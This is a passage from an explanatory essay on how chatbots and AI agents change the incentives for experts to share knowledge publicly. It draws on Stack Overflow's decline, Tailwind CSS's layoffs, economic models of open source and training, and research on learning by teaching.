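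Moderation and chatbots probably combined to reduce activity on Stack Overflow. People who disliked the site had few good alternatives until 2022, when they got chatbots that were polite and never closed a question as a duplicate. If Stack Overflow had treated newcomers better, some of them might have stayed, but the site would still have had to compete with chatbots that answer in seconds.

#### A move to private channels

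Experts may share as much as ever, but in places where researchers can't count it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, developers began joining programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram around 2020, where people asked questions more casually. jpluimers says many discussions have also moved to the code-hosting site GitHub.

Neither account includes measurements, and none seem to exist for the chat groups. The timing of a move to chat groups fits the decline of 2020 to 2022 better than the drop that followed, since programmers had no obvious reason to switch to Discord in the winter of 2022. Even so, some of the missing answers are probably in those groups.

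A discussion on a public GitHub project stays on record, and tools like the one Sun and colleagues built can find the reasons in it. A fix posted in a Discord group adds little to shared knowledge. It helps the members who see it that day, but search engines generally can't find it, so the next person with the same problem has to solve it again or ask a chatbot that has no access to it.

The largest private channel is now the chatbot. When people ask it questions they would once have asked on a public page, only they and the AI company can read the conversation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that this turns an open resource into a private one. Competing companies could all train on the public pages, but only the company that runs the chatbot can learn from its users' conversations.

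#### Fewer new problems

Programmers may have already asked most of the questions worth asking. jpluimers notes that people settled the fundamental questions on most subjects years ago and that few new programming languages have caught on in the last decade. Since the site forbids duplicates, an archive that already covers most questions would by itself reduce the number of acceptable new ones.

The gradual filling of the archive may well explain some of the decline before 2022, but it can't explain why the yearly total almost halved in 2024. New subjects also keep appearing. Kim and colleagues counted 6,503 tags first used in the year after ChatGPT's release. If the archive had been filling up in popular subjects, those subjects should have been losing share before ChatGPT as well, but Han and colleagues found no such shift from 2019 to 2022.

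### Whether models need the missing questions

Most of the questions that disappeared first were easy ones on popular subjects, which models could already answer from the archive of about 24 million questions. People still read the archive. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 53% of those who answered the question visited the site at least a few times a week, though people who fill in Stack Overflow's survey are presumably keener on the site than most. In the same survey, 68% said they rarely or never asked, answered, voted or commented.

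The archive is getting older, however, and software changes. An accepted answer from 2015 may describe a command that no longer exists, and readers used to rely on someone adding a comment that the method had changed. With few people posting, those corrections stop too. Sharma calls it ironic that AI systems are "thinning the source that created them" when people say those systems can't improve without human data.

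Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues think model-written text is a poor replacement, and they compare training on it to photocopying a photocopy, which gets a little worse each time. That was a reasonable concern in 2024 about models that learned mostly by imitating text. It applies less to agents that can test a fix even if nobody has posted the answer. They can also read the official documentation for a new version, as several Slashdot commenters pointed out.

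Agents can't test everything this way, and some of the most useful public answers report what happened to a person over a long time or in unusual conditions. For example, a database setting might work well for six months and then fail when a table gets too large, or a supplier's service might reject valid requests on the last day of the month. An agent working on a test copy for an hour won't see either problem. A programmer who has run into one can save strangers weeks of work by describing it, but she can do so on Stack Overflow only if somebody asks or if she takes the trouble to post both question and answer herself.

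## How the rewards for writing have changed

Nobody pays the programmer for taking that trouble, but she may take it anyway because a good public answer can earn her a reputation, readers, customers or a job offer. Language models have weakened some of these rewards and added a few new ones, which mostly go to different people.

### Reputation

Before chatbots, economists had estimated how much of the activity on Stack Overflow came from people hoping for a better job. In *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, Xu, Nian and Cabral compared users' activity before and after they found a new job. Someone who answers questions partly to impress employers has less reason to do so once hired. A new job also leaves people less free time, so the economists compared activity that earns reputation points, such as answering questions, with activity that doesn't, such as tidying other people's posts. Activity that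 earns points fell by 23.7%, and activity that doesn't fell by 7.4%. If the smaller drop captures the effect of being busier, career hopes explain the remaining difference of about 16 percentage points.

An earlier draft put the two figures at 25% and 8%. When Tsai (2015) posted that draft's abstract on a blog, in *A Study of Stack Overflow Careers*, readers suggested other explanations. One was that people have less time while settling into a new job, which the comparison largely accounts for. Another was that a new job often involves unfamiliar software, so experts become beginners again and have less to teach. That would reduce answers more than tidying, so the comparison alone can't rule it out, but Xu and colleagues report separate evidence against it.

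The estimate may understate the career motive, because people who have just found a job usually expect to look for another one someday. Still, users kept up more than three-quarters of their reputation-earning activity after finding a job. If reputation stopped helping people find work, they would probably post fewer public answers but not stop.

### When a good answer no longer proves skill

A reputation for good answers helps an expert only if other people couldn't easily have written those answers. When experts and non-experts can both use AI, the visible difference between their work narrows. Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland, calls this *signal compression*.

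Suppose an employer reads one good answer to a hard question and at first thinks there is a 50% chance that its author is an expert. Before chatbots, 90% of experts and 20% of non-experts could have written it, so the employer becomes 82% sure that the author is an expert. With chatbots, 95% of experts and 70% of non-experts can produce an answer that good, so the employer becomes only 58% sure. The same answer now raises the employer's confidence by 8 percentage points instead of 32, so it does about a quarter as much for the expert's reputation.

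A long record of good answers still helps. In this example, two good answers in a row used to make the employer 95% sure of the writer's skill, and now it takes ten. Answers from before November 2022 keep their old value as evidence, because their authors had no chatbot. Established experts can therefore rely on what they have already written, while newcomers have to write much more to prove the same skill.

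Employers have already run into this problem in hiring. According to Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse*, workers who sent better-written job proposals used to be more likely to get the job. Once workers could use language models, nearly all proposals looked good, and their quality no longer predicted who was hired. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* raises the possibility that firms will become less productive because they choose the wrong people more often. Years of public answers are harder to fake than a proposal, though, because strangers have tested and voted on them.

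Code contributions may lose value in a similar way. Fixing a bug in an open-source project used to show that a newcomer had taken the time to understand it. Learner asks in *After the vibe-code revolution, who’s going to pick up the garbage* why maintainers or employers should value a fix from someone who only ran a tool on the project.

#### Whether experts leave because of it

Ching looked for the effect on Stack Overflow by following 24,304 contributors over 17 months. According to the summary in InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), less established users tended to leave first. After 2022, high-reputation users left at an increasing rate and steadily closed the gap, while departures among less established users did not speed up in the same way. Ching concludes that experts leave because their expertise "is no longer distinct from a chatbot's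 answer."

The pattern fits signal compression, but other causes would also produce it. The number of questions was falling over the same period, which affects frequent answerers more than occasional ones. The gap might also have closed without AI. The least attached newcomers leave early, so those who remain are more committed and their departure rate levels off. Established users have more invested in the site, so more of their departures come later.

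Records of activity also show when someone stopped but not why. A better test would compare experts in subjects where chatbots answer well with experts in subjects where they don't, adjusting for the number of questions each group could have answered. If signal compression is the cause, the first group should leave sooner even when it has plenty of questions left to answer.

The acceptance rates that Kim and colleagues reported suggest that people who need an answer can still see some difference between experts and others. They can try a fix and soon learn whether it works, but an employer looking at a profile may never find out. Ching argues that signal compression also discourages effort in classrooms, workplaces and science, but the study's data come only from Stack Overflow.

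### Readers

Many people write partly because they like having readers, and a natural experiment suggests how much readers can matter. In October 2005, the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in mainland China. Editors elsewhere, such as those in Taiwan and Singapore, could still use it but had suddenly lost much of their audience. Zhang and Zhu (2011) found in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* that these editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average.

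The remaining editors cut back, although a standard theory of public goods predicts that they would do more, because each person's contribution matters more when fewer people share the work. Zhang and Zhu suggest that people get more enjoyment from contributing when the group is larger. Consistent with this, the editors who seemed to value the social side most cut back the most.

The block removed fellow editors as well as readers, so the study can't show which loss mattered more. Unlike the block, chatbots take readers away gradually and leave the writer free to find new ones. An expert whose page helps a chatbot answer questions may reach more people than before, but they don't comment or thank her. How discouraging that is probably depends on the writer. Some of the volunteers Arya and colleagues interviewed wanted to give something back, and believing that the page helps someone may be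 enough for them, but a blogger who writes for the discussion loses most of the reason to post.

### Customers

Tailwind CSS is a free tool that programmers use to style websites. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, earned money by selling ready-made page components and sponsorships, which people learned about when they visited the free documentation. In January 2026, its chief executive, Adam Wathan, said the company had just laid off 75% of its engineering team (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023, although Tailwind was more popular than ever, and revenue was down almost 80%.

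Gooding (2026), in *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*, adds that the team shrank from four engineers to one, and that without the layoffs the company would have been unable to pay salaries in about six months. The layoffs became public because a programmer had offered to add a version of the documentation that language models could read more easily. Wathan refused because it would reduce visits to the website and therefore customers. Gooding calls such a file largely symbolic, because AI companies can already collect the pages from the website.

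Lost visits explain only part of the fall in revenue. Visits fell by 40% but revenue fell by 80%, so each visit brought in only a third as much as before. One reason may be the company's pricing. An individual paid $299 once for all current and future components, so revenue depended on constantly finding new customers. Another may be that the product was text that a model can write. A visitor who reads every page of the documentation may still have an AI make the component instead of buying it.

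Tailwind is therefore good evidence that AI can hurt a business built around free documentation, but weaker evidence that most of the harm comes from losing readers.

#### A model of free software without readers

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) also uses Tailwind as an example. It presents an economic model of what happens when AI agents use free software on people's behalf. "Vibe coding" means telling an agent what to build and letting it choose and combine the parts, often without reading any documentation.

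In the model, a developer puts work into building a software package before she knows how good it is. She shares it if the reward from its users justifies the work of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. Only people who use the package directly bring her a reward, because they visit her pages, report bugs and learn her name. AI makes every package easier to use, which also makes new software easier to build, but it reduces the number of users who reward the developer.

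The table gives the model's results when 70% of use goes through AI, calculated with Koren and colleagues' preferred values. The first column of results assumes that only developers use AI and everyone else still reads the documentation.

| | Only developers use AI | Users rely on AI too |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of a given package to users | no change | +49% |
| Projects that developers start | +16% | −74% |
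| Packages shared | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Overall value to users | +5% | −36% |

In the second case, each package is about 50% more useful, but users have far fewer to choose from, and the loss outweighs the gain. As in the collapse model, the early evidence can be misleading. While professional developers are the main users of AI, they start more projects and quality improves. The decline begins only when other users stop visiting.

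Koren and colleagues also calculate that with 70% of use going through AI, building software becomes about 12% cheaper, so the average reward per user can fall by only 11% without developers starting fewer projects than before. Each AI user would therefore have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user. If AI users brought in nothing, at least 84% of developers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company contracts.

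That is a strict standard, because users could be better off with fewer packages if AI made each one easier to use. By the same formulas, users as a whole would be no worse off until the reward per user fell by about 45%. AI users would therefore need to bring in only about 35% as much as direct users, rather than 84%, which would be a much easier target for any scheme to pay developers.

The predictions also depend on how readily people switch between similar packages. Nobody has measured this for open-source software, so Koren and colleagues borrow an estimate from video games. They have some evidence that use can grow without the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* quotes Learner's description of their experiments with six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended had large increases in downloads, but the increases did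 not bring that engagement. Agents and automated systems also download packages repeatedly, so downloads may have risen faster than the number of people who benefit.

A more basic objection is that many people who write free software don't do it for attention. Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts that the problem is real for companies such as Tailwind, but argues that economists wrongly think of open source as a business model. He worked for Sentry, a software company, when he wrote this. Koren and colleagues cite a survey that supports part of the objection. It estimates that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly by letting employees work on it. An employee who maintains a package because her company runs on it keeps her salary even if few people visit the documentation.

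#### When somebody else pays

Later events at Tailwind fit this objection fairly well. PPC Land reports in *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* that companies including Vercel, Gumroad and Google AI Studio promised sponsorship within two days of the layoffs. In September 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify bought Tailwind Labs and brought its team in-house, according to Nichols (2026) in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*. Wathan (2026) writes in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that people install the framework over 110 million times a week and that Shopify, which relies on it, wants to keep it actively maintained.

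A company's source of income also affects what it wants from its documentation. While Tailwind Labs depended on sales to visitors, it had a reason not to make its pages too easy for machines to read. By contrast, Gooding reports that after Vercel bought Nuxt, another web tool, Nuxt made its paid components free and published versions of its documentation for language models. An owner that earns its money elsewhere can welcome machine readers as well as human ones.

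But few projects are popular enough for a large company to rescue them, and smaller ones may find it harder to attract sponsors. In a forum discussion titled *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??*, a user of the web framework Django worries that if visits to its documentation are falling too, the project can no longer promise sponsors a large audience. The site has no visitor statistics, so it is not known whether visits have fallen.

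### Payment for the archive

AI companies pay for some expert writing, but the money usually goes to whoever runs the website. In May 2024, Stack Overflow agreed to give OpenAI access to its questions and answers through a paid service, and it has a similar partnership with Google. By July 2025 the company had made data licensing a separate line of business, but the volunteers who wrote the answers got no share of the money.

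Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, studied how contributors reacted to four company announcements, three of them about AI. The post about OpenAI received 1,065 more negative votes than positive ones. The researchers also analysed 81 posts by users with more than 1,000 reputation points. They found that 99% of reactions about payment were negative, as were 98% of those about credit. One user complained, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free." These figures describe people who felt strongly enough to reply, so they can't show what most contributors thought.

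Credit is a separate problem from money. The site's licence lets anyone reuse an answer as long as they name the author and share any adapted version on the same terms. That works when someone copies an answer onto a web page. But a model trained on millions of answers usually can't identify which of them shaped a particular reply, so the author gets neither payment nor the reputation that used to take its place.

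Some contributors protested by deleting their answers or replacing them with gibberish, and others changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI. Moderators reversed many edits around the time of the OpenAI announcement. Scholtz and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether the deals caused people to leave. But the protests show that some experts who had written for free objected when a company sold their work.

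Sharing licensing revenue would help only a few contributors. Suppose a site with 58 million posts, about the size of Stack Overflow's archive, earned $58 million a year from licensing and divided all of it among contributors equally per post. Someone with 20 posts would get $20 a year, which is unlikely to change anybody's behaviour, though the $5,000 for someone with 5,000 posts might. A site that paid more for rare and difficult answers could reward the knowledge that models most lack, but it would first have to identify those answers.

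Koren and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, modelled on Spotify, in which AI companies would share subscription income with developers according to how often agents use each package. Agents already track which packages they load, so the records would be easy to collect. The same method could work for documentation that an agent looks up while it works, but it would be much harder to apply to explanations that a model learned in training. Payment by use would also tempt people to inflate the count with automated installations.

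AI companies also hire experts to write problems, model answers and corrections for training. The companies pay for expertise that public forums get for free, and the experts may well prefer this. But what they write generally belongs to the company, so other people can't read it, correct it or learn the author's name. In the collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues, such work makes the AI's advice more accurate without adding to public knowledge, unless the AI gives people the general lessons as well as the answers.

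### Keeping knowledge from the machine

Inside companies, writing things down can save an expert time. But according to *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026), some workers are withholding what they know from colleagues because they fear their companies could use it to train AI.

Their reasoning can be sound even when the risk is small. Suppose that a guide to an employee's work would save her 20 hours of answering questions over the next year, worth $1,500 to her, and that losing her job would cost her $50,000. If the guide raises her chance of losing the job by more than three percentage points, she is better off not writing it. Her employer might gain far more than $1,500 from the guide, but she would bear the risk.

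Staying silent protects an expert only if nobody else can explain the same thing. If three colleagues know it too, one of them may write it down, and she gains nothing by refusing. People therefore have the strongest reason to hide what only they know, such as a workaround for a faulty boiler, and this is also the knowledge a company is most likely to lose when they leave.

A report that some workers hold back doesn't show how many do, or how much their employers lose by it. It is also harder to hide knowledge in jobs that leave detailed records. In the Pony case, Claude could work out a programmer's principles from the code of past projects, and an employer might do the same with an employee's code and messages. A nurse or a machinist leaves much less of a record, so an employer would depend more on their willingness to explain. A firm could reduce workers' fear of losing their jobs by promising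 that those who document their work won't be let go because of it, though employees would have to believe the promise.

### Which experts gain and which lose

Experts do best when they write for an organisation that uses the result. Shopify now pays the Tailwind team whether or not anyone visits the documentation. A senior engineer who writes notes for her own AI agents saves her own time. Both depend on an employer that still values them after they have written down what they know.

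Independent writers who give away explanations to sell something else are in a weaker position. They lose the most when a model can also produce what they sell, as it could with Tailwind's components. A consultant who attracts clients through a blog may lose readers too, but clients who hire her to take responsibility for a difficult project still need a person.

Newcomers probably lose the most. Public writing often serves as a portfolio, and beginners usually start theirs with simple explanations of common problems. Those are the explanations chatbots write best, so fewer people will read a beginner's versions, and employers will learn less about the beginner from them. Some beginners will still write because they enjoy it or learn from it, and others may turn to evidence that is harder to fake, such as a live talk or a project they have maintained for several years.

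Experts with rare knowledge can still show that they can answer questions a chatbot can't, and they have more buyers for that knowledge than before. Someone who knows why a supplier's service rejects valid requests on the last day of the month can sell that knowledge to a client or an AI company, or keep it to herself and be the person her employer calls when it happens. If she posts it on a public forum, a model may soon repeat it to anyone who asks, without crediting her.

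## What experts learn by explaining

If the expert keeps that knowledge to herself, she may miss a chance to understand it better. Some of the volunteers Arya and colleagues interviewed wrote partly to learn. Since at least 1980, psychologists have studied *learning by teaching*, the understanding people gain by preparing to explain something and then explaining it.

### Why explaining teaches the explainer

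Suppose she does write up why the supplier's service rejects valid requests on the last day of the month. She has to pick out what matters from a day of logs and false leads and put it in an order a stranger could follow. She also has to recall much of it, which makes it easier to remember later. When she writes that the service "gets the date wrong", she realises she doesn't know whether it uses the wrong time zone or miscounts the days, so she runs another test. Then a reader asks whether the same thing happens in February, and she has to work that out too.

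*Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction* (Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues, 2021) reviews 25 articles on explaining to an absent or imaginary audience. Researchers have proposed three explanations for how this helps people learn, and all three could be right. Some think explaining is mainly memory practice. Others think it works because people have to organise the material, connect it to what they already know and notice what they have missed. A third group stresses the audience, since people who picture a reader may adapt their explanation and try harder.

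One experiment in the review, by Koh and colleagues, is particularly relevant to AI. University students studied a lesson on the Doppler effect, which makes a siren's pitch drop as it passes. Some then explained the lesson on video without notes, some wrote down what they remembered, some read a ready-made script aloud to the camera, and the rest did an unrelated task. On a later test, those who had explained the lesson did much better than those who had read the script, but no better than those who had written down what they remembered.

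This fits the memory-practice account, but Lachner and colleagues advise caution because reading a script aloud involves little thinking and perhaps little sense of an audience. In several other experiments, explaining did work better than plain recall.

### How large the gain is

Researchers usually report such gains as an *effect size*, written d or g. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Koh's study, students who explained without notes outscored those who read from a script, with an effect size of 0.58.

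Individual experiments disagree, so it helps to pool them. *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching* (2018), a meta-analysis of 28 studies by Keiichi Kobayashi, compared people who prepared to teach with people who only studied. Preparing to teach improved learning with an effect size of 0.35, and preparing and then teaching raised the effect size to 0.56. The gains also appeared on tests of deeper understanding and on delayed tests.

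Kobayashi (2024) looked at 39 studies and found that it seems to matter a great deal whether people know in advance that they will have to explain. People who studied expecting to teach, and then taught, gained 0.48 over people who only studied, while those who taught without having expected to did no better (−0.02).

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.48 means that the average person who expected to teach and then taught would outscore about 68% of those who only studied. If those who only studied averaged 60 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15, that person would score about 67.

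The second result suggests that an expert could lose most of the benefit before she decides whether to write. An engineer who expects to write up a bug has a reason to find out why her fix works. If she assumes that a chatbot will answer anyone who asks, she may stop as soon as the program no longer crashes. If a colleague later persuades her to explain the bug, the colleague may learn from it, but she may gain little. These effect sizes measure only what explaining adds to studying, so she would still have learned whatever she needed to find the fix.

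Expecting to explain provides only part of the benefit. In 14 studies where everyone expected to teach, those who taught gained 0.38 more than those who only prepared.

The −0.02 is uncertain because it comes largely from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. Some experiments varied both whether students were told to expect to teach and whether they then did. One found that explaining helped more when students had expected it, but several others didn't. Lachner and colleagues think most of those experiments were too small to detect the difference.

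### Explaining to oneself

Experts may get much of the benefit of explaining even without a reader. Bisra and colleagues pooled 64 studies of *self-explanation*, in which people explain material to themselves as they learn. Jarrett (2018), in *Self-explanation is a powerful learning technique*, reports that the studies covered nearly 6,000 people and found an average effect size of 0.55. People learned more by producing an explanation than by getting one from a teacher or a book, though getting one was better than having none. Part of the benefit seems to come from the content of the explanation and part from the work of producing it.

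People may learn more when they produce explanations themselves. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, lists a gain of 0.68 when prompts asked people to explain something and 0.24 when they only chose from ready-made explanations. The second figure comes from only two studies.

Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017) found in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* that self-explanation led to small to moderate gains on mathematics tests taken immediately afterwards, but they were more cautious about its effects in classrooms.

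Explaining to oneself sometimes works better than explaining to an absent audience. In a field experiment, trainee teachers who wrote explanations for themselves outperformed those who wrote for an imaginary fellow student by 0.59. The two groups did not differ in a laboratory version.

If experts learn about as much from explaining things privately as from publishing their explanations, they could publish less without learning less. Dominus may have learned as much from the plan he wrote mostly for himself as he would have from writing a blog post. Experts would lose the benefit only if they also stopped writing things out for themselves, which they might do if they could ask a model for an explanation whenever they needed one.

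### Whether it works for experts

Nearly all of these studies tested students, usually on a short lesson about something the researchers already understood. An expert documenting her own work differs from those students in several ways.

An expert usually explains in writing, which may teach her less than speaking. In one experiment, students who explained aloud how combustion engines work did better on new problems than those who explained in writing, by 0.67. In another, explaining on camera taught more than rereading, but explaining in writing didn't. In Kobayashi's later meta-analysis, the effect of expecting to teach held up after allowing for whether people wrote, but that doesn't show that writing teaches as much as speaking.

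Much of a specialist's work is also practical, and explaining has mostly failed to help people learn procedures. The experiments closest to an engineer's job involve finding faults in electrical circuits. In the first, students who explained a worked example solved later problems better than those who reread it. On unfamiliar problems, only students who started with little knowledge gained from explaining. Three more experiments with the same materials did not reproduce the result. If explaining mainly helps people who know little, a specialist may gain less than a student, at least when she writes about things she already understands well. She may gain more from explaining an unfamiliar bug, because she is partly a beginner there.

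#### Graduate students who teach

Feldon, Peugh and colleagues (2011), in *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills*, studied more advanced learners, 95 science graduate students in the first three years of their degrees. Of these, 49 taught and did research, and 46 only did research. Each student wrote a research proposal in the autumn and revised it by the spring, and raters scored both versions on ten skills.

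The students who also taught improved more on two of the ten skills: framing testable hypotheses and designing experiments. The paper gives effect sizes of 0.40 and 0.48 in its text and 0.58 and 0.63 in its figure captions, all roughly medium. If teaching made no difference, a result as strong as the one for experimental design would turn up in ten comparisons only about 2% of the time.

The researchers adjusted for the students' earlier research experience, scores on two reasoning tests and the quality of their first proposals. But the students didn't get their teaching posts at random, so those who taught may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

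Feldon and colleagues suggest that teaching gave the students more practice. Someone who helps a class with its experiments has to think through many different problems, while a research assistant often joins a project whose main questions are already settled. Explaining may therefore be only part of the reason teaching helped. An engineer who answers her colleagues' questions would still benefit, since she also works on problems she wouldn't have met otherwise.

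#### People who answer questions for years

If answering questions improves skill, the best answerers on a site like Stack Overflow should get better over time. The site's co-founder Jeff Atwood hoped it would trick programmers into becoming better communicators. In *Mining Stack Exchange*, Posnett, Warburg and colleagues tested the idea on Server Fault, a sister site for people who run computer systems, using data from May 2012. They measured an answer's quality by its score, which is its positive votes minus its negative votes.

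They split each person's time on the site in half and found that scores were nearly the same in both halves, for the top 5% of answerers and for everyone else. For people who had written more than ten answers, they also compared the first five with later ones. People who started well mostly stayed ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that people who start above or below average always stay there, the result was 0.49. The worst 5% improved somewhat, but people selected for a bad start tend to do better afterwards by luck alone.

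Posnett and colleagues conclude that the site's experts were already experts when they joined. That is a reasonable reading, but people could improve without their scores rising. Average scores on the site were falling over the period, so someone whose scores held steady may have been improving relative to everyone else. Votes also depend on how many readers have the same problem. And an answerer who sticks to what she already knows may learn little from answering, but she could still learn from explaining a new problem.

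No study on either side measured how well working experts understood a problem before and after writing about it. Researchers could test this directly by giving experienced engineers several unfamiliar faults, choosing at random which ones they write up, and checking months later which they can still diagnose without help. The student experiments are a reason to expect some benefit for experts, but they don't show how large it is.

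### Editing instead of composing

Editing a model's first draft falls somewhere between explaining and reading a script aloud. Koh found that people who read from a script learned less than students who explained from memory. People who chose from ready-made explanations also seem to gain less than people who produced their own. Both results suggest that people learn less from editing an explanation than from writing one.

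Unlike someone reading aloud, a careful editor compares each statement with what she remembers, looks up what she isn't sure of and adds information that wasn't available to the model. In one experiment that Lachner and colleagues cite, explaining still helped students who had the material in front of them, so having a text to work from doesn't necessarily remove the benefit.

An expert may notice fewer gaps in her understanding when she edits a fluent draft than when she writes from scratch, though. When she writes her own explanation, she gets stuck where her understanding runs out. A model will finish the sentence about the supplier's dates for her, perhaps by giving the time zone as the reason, since that is a common cause. The programmers who judged generated assertions missed about half of the incorrect ones, and an expert who misses an error in the draft won't run the extra test.

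Nobody has measured how much experts learn from editing a generated draft. If they learn little, AI could give readers more documentation while the experts who publish it learn less. The expert with notes on 30 problems published ten more pages a year with AI even though her reward had halved, but she no longer explained any of the problems herself.

An expert could keep more of the benefit of explaining by talking through the material before the model writes anything, as the programmer did in the Pony case before Claude wrote the file. Someone who dictates a rough explanation and then asks a model to tidy it up has already recalled and organised the material. This takes longer than editing a finished draft, so an expert under deadline pressure may not do it.

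### Fewer questions from juniors

Questions seem to increase the benefit of explaining. In *Interactivity*, Kobayashi (2019) compared *indirect teaching*, such as writing an explanation or recording a video, with *direct teaching*, or explaining face to face. The table gives the gains over people who only studied. Each percentage is the share of the study-only group that the average person in that row would outscore, assuming a bell curve.

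| What people did | Effect size | Share outscored | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied, expecting to write or record an explanation | 0.27 | 61% | 18 |
| Studied, expecting to explain face to face | 0.50 | 69% | 10 |
| Expected to write or record an explanation, and did | 0.48 | 68% | 12 |
| Expected to explain face to face, and did | 0.84 | 80% | 4 |

Kobayashi suggests that a learner's questions make the explainer re-examine what she knows, that the learner's reactions show her which parts were unclear, and that people try harder when the learner is present. Questions can't account for all of the benefit, because some studies found that face-to-face teaching helped more even when learners couldn't ask any.

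The 0.84 figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only four comparisons. Having a listener can also hurt learning. In two of the later experiments with electrical circuits, students who explained the example over a webcam to a person who only listened did worse afterwards than students who reread it. Kobayashi also warns that the experiments were mostly done in artificial settings, whereas real teachers may know their pupils better, feel more responsible for them and teach them repeatedly. The difference might also be smaller for adults.

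When junior engineers take their questions to a chatbot, a senior engineer gets fewer chances to explain things face to face. How much learning she loses depends on which questions she stops getting. She probably learns nothing from explaining how to set up the development environment for the twentieth time, but she may learn a lot when a junior asks why the system needs two databases, because she may discover that it no longer does. If juniors take only routine questions to chatbots, she is interrupted less and loses little. On Stack Overflow, however, hard questions declined along with easy ones, and something similar may happen inside companies. Nobody has measured whether experts who get fewer questions learn more slowly.

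### Explaining to an AI pupil

A language model could stand in for some of the missing pupils. *Chrysalis* (Arun, Vader and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model plays a pupil who starts out knowing nothing about a topic and learns whatever the student teaches it. In a test of the system, 36 computer science students each taught the AI one topic from their course and then had an AI tutor teach them another.

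The students wrote about twice as much when teaching as when the AI tutored them, a median of 565 words per conversation compared with 284. But the experiment couldn't show whether they learned more by teaching or by being tutored. The final quiz was so easy that the median score was ten out of ten for both topics, and students had already covered the material in class. Eleven students did better on the topic they had taught, twelve did better on the topic the AI had tutored them in, and twelve did equally well on both.

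Teaching a machine may have a drawback. A model classified 24% of the students' messages to the tutor as showing some awareness of the limits of their own understanding, compared with 10% of their messages to the pupil. Arun and colleagues suggest that people find it more acceptable to admit uncertainty when they are learners. If teachers hide their uncertainty even from a machine, they may miss some of the gaps that explaining should reveal, although they could notice a gap without mentioning it.

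Uchida, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI*, tried the idea on English vocabulary. Ten university students corrected sentences that misused a word and then explained the correction to a model playing a beginner, which asked them questions for three minutes. Most remembered more words three and seven days later than they did after a version of the lesson without the model. One student, who found the system stressful, scored 60 percentage points lower with it.

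The study had ten students and each test had ten words, so one word changes a student's score by ten percentage points. The researchers don't report whether the overall gain was larger than chance would produce. The AI pupil also kept asking some students the same questions, and they learned to predict them. Arun and colleagues cite three other studies in which people who taught an AI pupil learned more than a control group, so the method may well work for students, but there is no comparable evidence for experts.

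Experts already explain things to AI when they write notes for coding agents. When an agent misreads a note and changes the wrong file, the author learns that something was unclear or missing. Kobayashi describes experiments in which tutors understood the material better after watching their pupils take a test than after teaching them a second time. Similarly, an engineer who watches an agent work from her notes may learn something about her own system. She will learn less if she just tells the agent to fix its mistake and update the notes.

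Another reason an AI pupil can't fully replace a junior colleague is that the junior will eventually become an expert, and in the meantime does useful work that gives the senior a practical reason to teach.

### Novices who pay with routine work

Novices usually can't afford to pay an expert for years of training, and an employer that pays for it may lose them to a rival afterwards. Many professions solve this problem by having novices do routine work for less than it is worth. According to *The AI Becker problem*, an article in the economist Luis Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, that income no longer pays for the training.

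Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the bargain between one senior and one novice. AI raises the level of output a novice must reach to be useful, because she has to do better than the AI. It can also raise the level she reaches once fully trained, if she produces more with AI than without it. Training is profitable for the senior when these two levels are far enough apart.

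They measure that distance with the *expertise leverage ratio*, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, the senior has less knowledge to sell, the training period gets shorter, and further progress in AI may make training not worth offering.

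Suppose a novice who barely beats the AI brings in $100,000 a year and a fully trained colleague brings in $300,000. The ratio is 3, which is high enough to guarantee that the bargain holds. A better model then raises the two figures to $150,000 and $360,000. Both people are more productive, but the ratio has fallen to 2.4, which is too low to guarantee it.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) applies this to a law firm. Associates who start on more advanced work finish their training sooner, so the firm has less time to profit from them before they can leave. As a remedy, Luis Rayo prefers that universities teach more of the general principles that would let beginners start above the AI's level.

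*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models which experts novices learn from. Each working expert needs a fixed amount of routine work done. Machines can do part of it, and novices do the rest. Each novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert they work for. Novices prefer to learn from the best, so only the better experts can hire.

Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert needs five novices for routine work. The 20 best experts train all the novices. If AI takes over one novice's share of the work, each expert needs only four, and the 25 best experts train all the novices. Every novice still has a job, but 20 of them learn from experts ranked 21st to 25th instead of from the top 20. Those 20 become slightly worse experts and later slightly worse teachers. Output rises at first because AI does its share of the work better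 than the novices did and five more experts are working, but skill then grows more slowly in each generation.

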